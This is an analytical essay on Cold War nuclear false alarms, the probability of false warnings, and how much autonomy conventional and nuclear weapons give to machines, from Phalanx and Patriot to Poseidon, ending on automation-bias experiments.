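| Alarm | What the machine reported | Who checked it, and against what | Time taken | Forces alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | A possible missile threat | NORAD and Strategic Air Command, against the missing impact predictions | Unclear | None known |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Officers at three command posts, against satellites and radars | Doubts within a minute, judged false in six to eight | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
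| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Officers at four command posts, against the sensors and one another's screens | Doubts within minutes, alert over after 33 | Bomber crews started engines, and one airborne command post took off |
| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | One missile, then four more | Petrov, mainly against his idea of what an attack would look like | About five minutes | None known |

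The Thule radar had been working for five days when it picked up the moon. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so its computer could match the echo to a recent pulse and place the object far closer than it was. The better-documented reason for doubting that this was an attack is that there were no impact predictions. In a popular version of the story, a NORAD officer asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, heard that he was in New York for the United Nations, and decided that nobody would attack that day. Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

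In November 1979, NORAD was testing its new computers with a simulated Soviet attack when the simulation appeared on the live warning display. The computers automatically sent it to the other command posts, as they would have sent a real warning. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the test software had moved into the regular display for reasons nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

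Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a memo enclosed with William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute, because some sensors reported to them directly. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected nothing, and the satellites had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from the arrival of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Both figures could be right if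 the officers decided the warning was false before NORAD gave its formal assessment.

Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and no nuclear force had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown's account deserves more weight because he wrote within two weeks and could question the commanders, but he also wanted to reassure the president. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy at the White House, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" in a note printed in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, and said it was impossible to work out what had happened.

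A chip that cost 46 cents probably caused the alarms of 1980. It was part of the equipment that formatted NORAD's warnings as messages, and it replaced some zeros in the routine test message with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, reports that at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, where nobody had seen signs of a launch. Strategic Air Command's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

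According to Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the missile count displayed at Strategic Air Command jumped from 2 to 200, and six minutes after the first false display it was 2,020. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing for 12 minutes and then also showed 200. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 long-range missiles that had all landed already, which officers there had reason to doubt because the Pentagon had not been hit. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed a missile. Three days later the same fault caused bomber crews to start their engines again, in an alert that lasted 17 minutes, although NORAD had installed a program to catch it.

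Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was running a shift at the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites, south of Moscow. The computers reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, and that he did not fully trust a system the military had rushed into service. The ground radars had detected nothing, but they could not yet rule out an attack, because real missiles would not have come into range for several more minutes. Soviet investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the satellite's designers had not allowed for.

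### The telephone calls to Brzezinski

The best-known story from these years appears in the memoirs of Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski, heard the story from him, and later ran the CIA. Odom woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning and said that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before he telephoned Carter. Odom then called back and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before he meant to ring the president, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

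Four dates are possible, and none fits all the details.

- **9 November 1979.** The National Security Archive chose this date in 2012. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits, and 250 is close to the number of submarine missiles on NORAD's display. But histories of the alarm place it in the middle of the morning, Washington time, and six to eight minutes left little room for three calls.
- **3 June 1980.** This alarm began at about the right hour and lasted long enough. The faulty chip could have produced 2,200, which contains only twos and zeros, though not 250. Odom was also listening that night. A note of his, quoted by the National Security Archive, describes the conference call as "eerie". The cause does not fit, because nobody was running an exercise.
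- **19 November 1979.** Brzezinski himself gave this date in 2013, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. No other known record mentions an alarm that night.
- **3 October 1979.** The Pentagon rang Odom at four in the morning, but about a single missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that duty officers had considered a different kind of call, which would have brought him in.

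Carter wrote on Brown's memo that the November alarm "should have been reported to me immediately". He could have written this whether Brzezinski had kept the calls to himself or had never received any, so it does little to settle which happened.

The date is therefore uncertain. Brzezinski, or Gates in retelling the story, may have combined two alarms. The June date is slightly more likely, because people are more likely to remember being woken by a call than hearing a technical explanation afterwards.

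### How often the alarm went off

From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers called 3,703 routine missile display conferences about harmless heat sources or after someone had adjusted a sensor. Hart and Goldwater list the more serious conferences separately.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
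| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore had to consider a possible threat about once every four days. Two of the four threat assessment conferences dealt with the alarms of November and June. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon misidentified part of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. It reported the launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact about 150 nautical miles off the coast. This alarm woke Odom. He told Brzezinski that it made him wonder what to do with the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

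In March 1980, the Soviet navy fired four missiles near the Kuril Islands to train its crews. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that the area one of them seemed able to reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes. The satellites and radars had correctly detected a real launch, and officers only had to decide where the missile was going.

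These figures leave out many equipment faults. NORAD's spokesmen thought that a computer or communications device sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

### Why most warnings are false

Attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor will produce mostly false warnings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 270 years. Suppose also that a sensor detects every real attack and gives a false alarm once in 300 days, on average.

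Over 30 million days, there would be 300 attacks and about 100,000 false alarms. Only 300 of the 100,300 warnings, about 0.3 per cent, would be right. An officer who dismissed every warning would be right 99.7 per cent of the time but would miss every attack.

Now add a second sensor that is just as good and fully independent of the first. It would confirm all 300 attacks. It would also be wrong on the same day as the first sensor about once in every 300 false alarms, or 333 times. When both sensors gave a warning, there would be a real attack in 300 cases out of 633, or about 47 per cent. In general:

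chance that a double warning is right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f²)

Here *p* is the daily chance of an attack and *f* is each sensor's daily chance of a false alarm. The second sensor makes a warning almost 160 times more credible, but that figure comes from multiplying *f* by itself, which is correct only if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. A shared fault, such as an error in a computer that handles both signals, sets off both sensors at once. The table shows how quickly shared faults remove the benefit of a second sensor.

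| Share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a shared fault | Chance that a double warning is right |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.8% |
| All | 0.3% |

The example understates the value of a second sensor because it counts two false alarms on the same day as agreement, even if they are hours apart. Real officers compare readings at the same moment. If the alarms had to come within ten minutes of each other, a double warning from two independent sensors would be right more than 98 per cent of the time. Unrelated faults would hardly ever coincide, so nearly all false double warnings would come from faults that affect both sensors.

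In November 1979, screens in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon all showed an attack because they were displaying the same test data from the same computers. The three command posts were therefore not independently confirming one another's warnings. Similarly, when Petrov's warning system reported five missiles, the later warnings added very little to the first, because whatever had caused the satellite's first error was still in its view.

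The right response also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raises the daily chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the same single warning is right about 23 per cent of the time, and a double warning about 99 per cent. An officer who follows the news can take the crisis into account. David Wright, a physicist, points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that relations were fairly calm in November 1979, which made the officers more sceptical. If an identical false alarm had come during a crisis, they would have had good reason to be less sceptical.

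### Whether human judgement saved the day

American officials concluded from these alarms that people had corrected the machines. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system put human judgement "in a position to override computer mistakes", and in 1980 he wrote of "human safeguards". Hart and Goldwater agreed that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information. In each case people did recognize the error, but a machine could have made many of the same checks.

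According to Hart and Goldwater, officers rejected the June warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts had received different numbers. Software can make all three comparisons. It could also have flagged in 1960 that the Thule system had predicted no impacts. After June 1980, NORAD automated several such checks. It added a code that detected corrupted messages, a program that traced each message through the equipment, and an alarm that sounded whenever a message with missile numbers went out.

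The best argument for the American officers is that they could use a check nobody had prepared for that particular failure. The program NORAD installed after 3 June to detect the fault missed it on 6 June. The officers recognized it again within minutes by looking at another screen and talking to one another. After the first June alarm, NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had opened a continuous telephone line so that people could overrule a false display at once. They planned to keep it open until a review of the whole system was complete, according to a fact sheet that Carter saw on 5 June and the National Security Archive has published.

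Petrov used contextual judgement, which would have been much harder to program. He could not tell from the satellite data that the warning was false. He relied on his belief that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, his knowledge of how the system had been built, and a general sense that the warning was implausible. His decision was sensible, but it could easily have been wrong. His main argument, about the number of missiles, would have led to the wrong conclusion in November 1979, when the false attack was as large as a real one. It would also have failed if the United States had fired five missiles by accident, or to destroy Soviet command posts before a larger strike.

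The duty controller at Strategic Air Command exercised very little judgement on 3 June. His instructions were to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack, a rule that a computer could have followed. Strategic Air Command later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before raising an alert.

Hart and Goldwater defended the original order as prudent, because bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape. At the State Department, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980) assured the secretary of state that the computer performed only a "burglar alarm function" and had no direct role in decisions to retaliate. This was true, but the alarm had still led crews to start the engines of nuclear bombers. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see such preparations and raise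 their own alert, which could alarm the Americans. A defence official replied that he hoped the Soviets had "as secure a system as we do".

### Mistakes that people made

People had also created the conditions for these alarms. NORAD's staff knew that testing software on the live warning computers was risky and had asked for a separate system, but their superiors refused for lack of money. After the alarms, the Air Force quickly set up a separate test centre. GAO testified in 1985 that fixing the chip and the test arrangements had cost more than $16 million.

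The investigation of the first June alarm caused the second. NORAD set up its computers as they had been on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred while the computers were still connected to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Later attempts to make the chip fail were unsuccessful, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that news.

Procedures could also trigger a further alert after people had correctly judged an alarm to be false. By the time the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference on 3 June, all the command posts believed the data were false. He called it to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command had standing arrangements to ready its airborne command post whenever such a conference met. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air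 for several hours.

The Soviet Union had a very similar accident before the American one. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the website GlobalSecurity, records that the warning centre at Irkutsk reported a Chinese missile on 13 January 1978. Its staff, preparing for a visit by a senior party official, had started a device that simulated an attack.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the American alarms, argues that officials blamed cheap chips and individual slips to avoid examining the design of the whole system. He treats such failures as normal in complicated systems and thinks the outcome could have been worse, for instance if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment. His argument fits the sequence of events well. In March 1980 NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that strict safeguards would keep the November alarm from happening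 again. The safeguards may have prevented another false alarm from test data, but the chip failed less than three months later. In 1985 GAO found that false events at NORAD were continuing.

Officers can also be too sceptical. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were wrong, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began at that moment.

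### How much a near miss can prove

All the known false alarms ended without a nuclear war. If one had led to one, there might have been no inquiry afterward, so the known cases cannot show how reliable people are. Conventional weapons provide a less one-sided record because fatal mistakes, such as the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, can be investigated afterward.

Four peaceful outcomes are too few to show that the risk of war was low. If each alarm had carried a one-in-four chance of war, all four would still have ended peacefully about 32 per cent of the time. The one-in-four figure is only illustrative, and what happened during each alarm is better evidence of the risk than the number of alarms. No American alarm reached a missile attack conference, and officers had serious doubts within minutes. A very high risk is therefore implausible for these alarms, but this evidence is little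 help in judging the risk from an alarm that came during a crisis or affected both kinds of sensor.

Secrecy further shrinks the sample of known false alarms. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis remained almost unknown for decades. The public did not learn of a six-second alarm on 28 May 1980, caused by the same chip, until the government released Brown's reports. Brown had told Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but should fix the problem "with a minimum of publicity". In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone".

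Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the June incidents brought the United States close to nuclear war, while GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both may be right, since bombers could have taken off too early without anyone ordering an attack.

The largest gap in the evidence is how the people with the final decision would have responded. Petrov could only report what he believed to officers above him, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a nuclear war, as is often said. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for the ground radars, which would have detected nothing. Korobushin said that Soviet leaders had about ten minutes to decide after the radars confirmed an attack, so on his timetable a report from Petrov would not have been enough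 for a launch. But the leaders might also have acted on the satellite warning alone, in a month when relations were very bad. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute away from telling Carter so, but nobody knows what Carter would have said.

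## Comparison with conventional autonomous weapons

Crews of conventional air and missile defences, unlike the officers who handled the nuclear false alarms, have fired many times, sometimes at their own side's aircraft. People who say nuclear systems had little autonomy are usually comparing them with these defences.

### The Pentagon's definition

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon can meet this definition even if someone is watching it and can stop it. The Pentagon calls such a weapon "operator-supervised", also known as having a human on the loop.

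A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator must select a particular target or group, such as a single aircraft or one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a type of target. A missile sent against one particular radar is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if sent to look for any radar of a certain model.

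The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Michael Horowitz, a scholar of nuclear stability who had joined the Pentagon by the time of the revision (Breaking Defense, 2023). Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve each shot. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Supervised defences that protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from these approvals, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people.

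The Pentagon's revision of the directive is overdue. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. Citing the Washington Post, the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) wrote in late September, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, that the government had still not published a new version. Other countries can draw the line elsewhere because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, they have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

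### Weapons in service

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that American warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. Its radar detects objects in the sky, and its computer uses their speed and course to determine whether they threaten the ship. In automatic mode, the gun then fires at threats without human approval. A missile flying at just under the speed of sound covers the last mile in about five seconds, so the crew's main decision is whether to turn automatic mode on. Under the directive, Phalanx in this mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In February 1991 the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile, and the Phalanx on a nearby frigate mistakenly fired at the cloud and hit the battleship.

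Aegis is the computer system that controls the radars and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. The crew can approve each shot, or they can write rules in advance, such as to engage anything that approaches from a certain direction above a certain speed. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at whatever matches the rules unless somebody stops it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted missile defence, recommends a target and an operator presses a button to engage. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator intervenes. A crew can therefore move either system between the Pentagon's two categories by changing a setting.

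The Israeli Harpy, which dates from around 1990, operates with less human control than any of these. It is a *loitering munition*, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target. Its operators program the area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The Harpy then flies there and dives on a radar that emits a matching signal. No one approves the particular target, and the early model seems to have had no radio link for calling off the attack.

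Most drones with *autonomous terminal guidance* are semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target. The pilot finds it on a video screen and marks it, and software keeps the marked object in the centre of the picture while the drone flies the last few hundred yards. The software is mainly there so that the drone can keep tracking the target if jamming cuts the radio link, which tends to happen just as the drone comes down low.

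### How far the newest weapons choose for themselves

Ukraine provides the best evidence of what such drones do in combat. Kateryna Bondar, who has studied Ukrainian drone development, reported in March 2025 that terminal guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. She did not find fully autonomous weapons in general use. A few months later, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Its evidence included a powerful processor recovered from the wreckage. The claim is plausible, but we can't tell from the processor whether the drone or a pilot selected the target.

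The American evidence is more about plans. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as keeping a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions", and describes an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

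That assurance is hard to reconcile with Phalanx unless "AI" means only recent software that learns from data. Judging whether a weapon is autonomous today is also difficult because, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A commander could remove that limit with an order, and an outsider examining the weapon would see no change.

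International rules would not currently prevent this. Tan, again citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from a draft text on the last day of United Nations talks in September 2026. One would have required people to review AI-identified targets before a strike.

It appears that software now commonly controls the last seconds of an attack on a target that a person has chosen. Weapons that search an area and select their own targets have existed since the Harpy, but there is very little reliable evidence of how often anyone uses the newer ones that way.

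### Function by function

The table divides each system's work into six functions. "Beforehand" means a person gave permission for a period or a class of targets, without approving the particular shot. The entry for NORAD's computers includes the missile force that would have acted on their warnings, because the computers did nothing after classification. Perimeter has two rows because the witnesses disagree about it.

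| System | Detect | Classify | Select a target | Authorize | Fire | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person, beforehand | Machine | Person can stop it |
| Aegis, automatic mode | Machine | Machine, by the crew's rules | Machine | Person, beforehand | Machine | Person can stop it |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person, beforehand | Machine | Person can stop it |
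| Patriot, semi-automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine recommends, person accepts | Person | Person | Person can stop it |
| Harpy, early model | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person, beforehand | Machine | Probably nobody |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Person | Person | Person | Person | Machine makes the final approach | Person, if the radio link holds |
| SAGE with BOMARC | Machine | Person | Person | President beforehand, then an officer | Person commits, machine steers | Unclear after launch |
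| NORAD's computers and the missile force | Machine | Machine, then person | Person, in the war plan | President | Person | Nobody after launch |
| Perimeter, with officers | Machine | Machine, then person | Person, in the war plan | Leader beforehand, then officers | Person launches the command rockets | Leader, before launch |
| Perimeter, fully automatic | Machine | Machine | Person, in the war plan | Leader, beforehand | Machine | Leader, before launch |
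| Safeguard, after release | Machine | Machine | Machine | President, beforehand | Machine | Person can stop it |

The claim that nuclear systems had less autonomy holds for the long-range missiles that the superpowers aimed at each other. People chose the targets, and in the United States a person also had to decide to attack and crews had to carry out the attack. The Soviet Perimeter system probably also kept a person in the last step.

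The claim is wrong for Safeguard. After release, its computers did everything that Phalanx does in automatic mode, five years before Phalanx entered service. Safeguard would easily meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. It might have qualified for the exemption from senior review, because it was a supervised system defending a missile field with underground launch crews against a massed attack. Because its warheads were nuclear, it would presumably have been subject to separate nuclear safety rules.

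SAGE resembles today's drones more than its age suggests. The BOMARC missile would be semi-autonomous under the directive, because an officer chose its target. SAGE's computers also searched for targets, which a drone pilot watching a video screen still does by eye.

Whether a weapon defends or attacks predicts its autonomy better than its type of warhead does. Engineers gave the most autonomy to nuclear and conventional defences against fast missiles, and people kept more control over weapons meant for foreign territory. The Harpy is the main exception in the table, because it attacks and chooses its own target.

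Read literally, the Pentagon's directive would classify even a fully automatic Perimeter as semi-autonomous. Soviet planners had fixed the missiles' targets long before any crisis, so the system would have attacked only targets that people had selected, and the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to time its own shots. A lawyer might reply that selecting a target "for engagement" includes deciding to engage it, and that nobody wrote the directive for Soviet command rockets. But the main doubt with strategic nuclear weapons is whether to fire at all, while in a conventional battle the war has already started and the usual doubt is whether the object on the screen is an enemy.

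The conventional weapon most similar to an automatic Perimeter may be a mine. Somebody arms it and leaves, and a physical signal sets it off. The directive does not apply to mines.

It does not cover NORAD's computers either, because they were not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses a broader approach that would treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That approach fits the nuclear case much better, since the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came from computers that could not fire anything.

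### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In the better-documented case, the crew decided to fire but still had very little control over what happened.

Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It was apparently flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

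The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were far too broad. The programmers had based them on the many such missiles in use around the world, rather than on the much narrower threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to recognize generic threats but not to spot false alarms. Their battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The board also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft was about to change course.

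The Patriot crew met the first two conditions for direct human control, because the missile would not have launched without their action and they were allowed to hold fire. They did not meet the third, because almost everything they knew about the object came from the computer that had misidentified it. The officers who dealt with NORAD's false alarm in June 1980 had a second screen and colleagues on the telephone, while the Patriot crew had only one display, received no transponder signal from the object, and had a strong reason to fear for their own lives.

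In the second shootdown, on 2 April, a Patriot unit hit a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case they had to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If Scharre is right, someone took the step needed for a launch without meaning to launch. That would be a worse failure of control than the first shootdown, because the Tornado's attackers at least knew they were making a decision.

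Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 made a similar error. His equipment warned him that a radar had locked on to him, and he fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, noted in a 2005 report on Patriot's performance that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack but not for the war they were in. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past as many as 60 Patriot units. There were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate would eventually kill someone. Nuclear warning officers have the same problem. A Patriot crew who knew that Iraq's air force was not flying had good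 reason to doubt any report of an air-launched missile, but they had only a minute to think of it.

The panel sensibly recommended giving operators more control, but people also misread correct information from computers. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing while men in the control room reported that it was diving towards them. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, mistook an American fighter for an anti-ship missile over the Red Sea and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived.

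### Why some machines got more freedom

A simple calculation helps to explain where designers let machines fire. Suppose a warning has a probability *p* of being correct. Failing to fire at a real attack costs *D*, and firing at a false one costs *E*. Firing on the warning is then the better choice when:

p × D > (1 − p) × E

A nuclear launch requires far more confidence in a warning than a ship's missile defence does. In an invented example, an unanswered missile would kill 30 sailors and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. Firing would save lives on average if the warning had more than about a 6 per cent chance of being right. If a needless nuclear launch would kill 100 million people, and waiting during a real attack would cause one million additional deaths, the warning would need more than a 99 per cent chance of being right. In the worked example of false alarms, a warning from two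 independent sensors was right 47 per cent of the time on an ordinary day and only about 99 per cent of the time in a crisis.

The calculation applies to people as well as machines, so it doesn't by itself explain why a person should decide. A person should decide because, given some time, they can find out more and revise *p*, for example by telephoning the radar station or considering whether an attack makes political sense. On a ship with five seconds left, nobody can learn anything useful, so waiting for a human decision only adds delay. A president has a few minutes, and a secure second strike makes it less dangerous to wait longer.

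Large errors are also harder to correct. The Army could change its procedures after the Tornado was lost, and the war went on much as before. The Pentagon's directive openly accepts this kind of risk. It requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and explains that this does not mean never engaging targets. No official would apply that standard to an accidental nuclear strike on a city, which the rules say must never happen.

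The setting also matters because, as Horowitz and colleagues observe, rule-based machines often do well in predictable surroundings and badly in unfamiliar ones. Phalanx has to recognize a fast object closing on its ship, usually over open sea. Safeguard had to deal with objects falling through a nearly empty sky. Patriot's designers had prepared for much the same problem, but in 2003 the Army put it under some of the busiest airspace in the world. A decision to start a nuclear war depends on the intentions of foreign leaders, which no sensor can measure.

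Some newer weapons recognize targets with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. An enemy can design images or signals that cause such a network to give wrong answers with high confidence, and Horowitz and colleagues knew of no complete remedy in 2019. They judged these systems too immature to run nuclear operations without human control.

Engineers can also test conventional weapons much more realistically. Navies fire Phalanx at towed targets and drones, and Aegis crews have fought off real missiles in the Red Sea since 2023. The directive requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after important software changes. Safeguard's engineers could only simulate a battle, and nobody can realistically test a president's decision.

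A test helps only if somebody acts on the result. The Defense Science Board found that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemies had performed badly in many exercises before 2003, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A more recent survey gives some reason for concern about the next generation of systems. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO questioned officials in charge of ten weapons and tools that use AI, some of which identify targets automatically. Six had identified risks in using them operationally, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring them after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300.

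### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed torpedo driven by a small nuclear reactor. It is highly autonomous, but humans probably make the decision to launch it in the ordinary way. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018, and in October 2025 he said Russia had launched one from a submarine and run it on its reactor for the first time. Its range may be 6,000 miles or more. At 80 miles an hour, a speed within published estimates, it would take about three days to travel 6,000 miles.

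A Poseidon torpedo would have to navigate by itself for days and perhaps avoid attempts to stop it. Deep water blocks almost all radio signals, so the crew that launched it might have no way to call it back. A ballistic missile also steers itself and cannot be called back, but its flight lasts about 30 minutes. A Poseidon launched at the start of a war could arrive after the two governments had agreed to end the war.

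Under the Pentagon's definition, Poseidon is semi-autonomous if an officer assigns it a particular port and it can attack nothing else, even if it navigates there by itself. Putin has also named aircraft carrier groups as possible targets. A carrier can move more than 1,500 miles in three days, so the nuclear-armed torpedo would have to search for it. Poseidon could still be semi-autonomous if it searched for one particular group that an operator had selected, but it would be autonomous if it attacked any carrier group it found. It is unclear whether it can do either.

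Horowitz and colleagues warn that an enemy might hack an uncrewed nuclear weapon or that its owner might lose control of it. They also recognise that a government might want one, because a torpedo that could get past enemy defences would strengthen its second strike. They expect countries worried about their ability to retaliate to accept riskier forms of autonomy, which is consistent with Russia giving missile defence as a reason for building Poseidon.

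Russia has not published the procedure for launching Poseidon. Most likely, the president would order a launch through the same command system used for other nuclear weapons, and a submarine's crew would carry out the order. In that case, a person would decide to attack, with no more help from machines than in a missile launch. If the navy instead sent a Poseidon to wait near a foreign coast, the launch would only put the weapon in place, and control would depend on who or what could send the signal to attack. There is no good public evidence that Russia plans to use Poseidon that way.

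## Experiments on trust, threats and simulated crises

The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software, but nobody can rerun those engagements without it to see what the crews would have done. Experimenters can make that kind of comparison with volunteers. They have tested whether people check a machine's advice, whether an automated nuclear threat works better than an ordinary one, and how language models behave when they choose the moves in a simulated crisis.

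### Following a machine's advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students had to stay on course in a simple flight simulator while watching a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer that announced when a gauge needed attention and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

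The computer occasionally failed to announce an event. Students with the computer responded to 59 per cent of these events, while students without it responded to 97 per cent. Psychologists call such a miss an *omission error*. The computer also sometimes gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, which is a *commission error*. In missile warning, an operator would make a commission error by believing a false attack on NORAD's screen despite normal radar readings, and an omission error by overlooking a real attack because no alarm had sounded.

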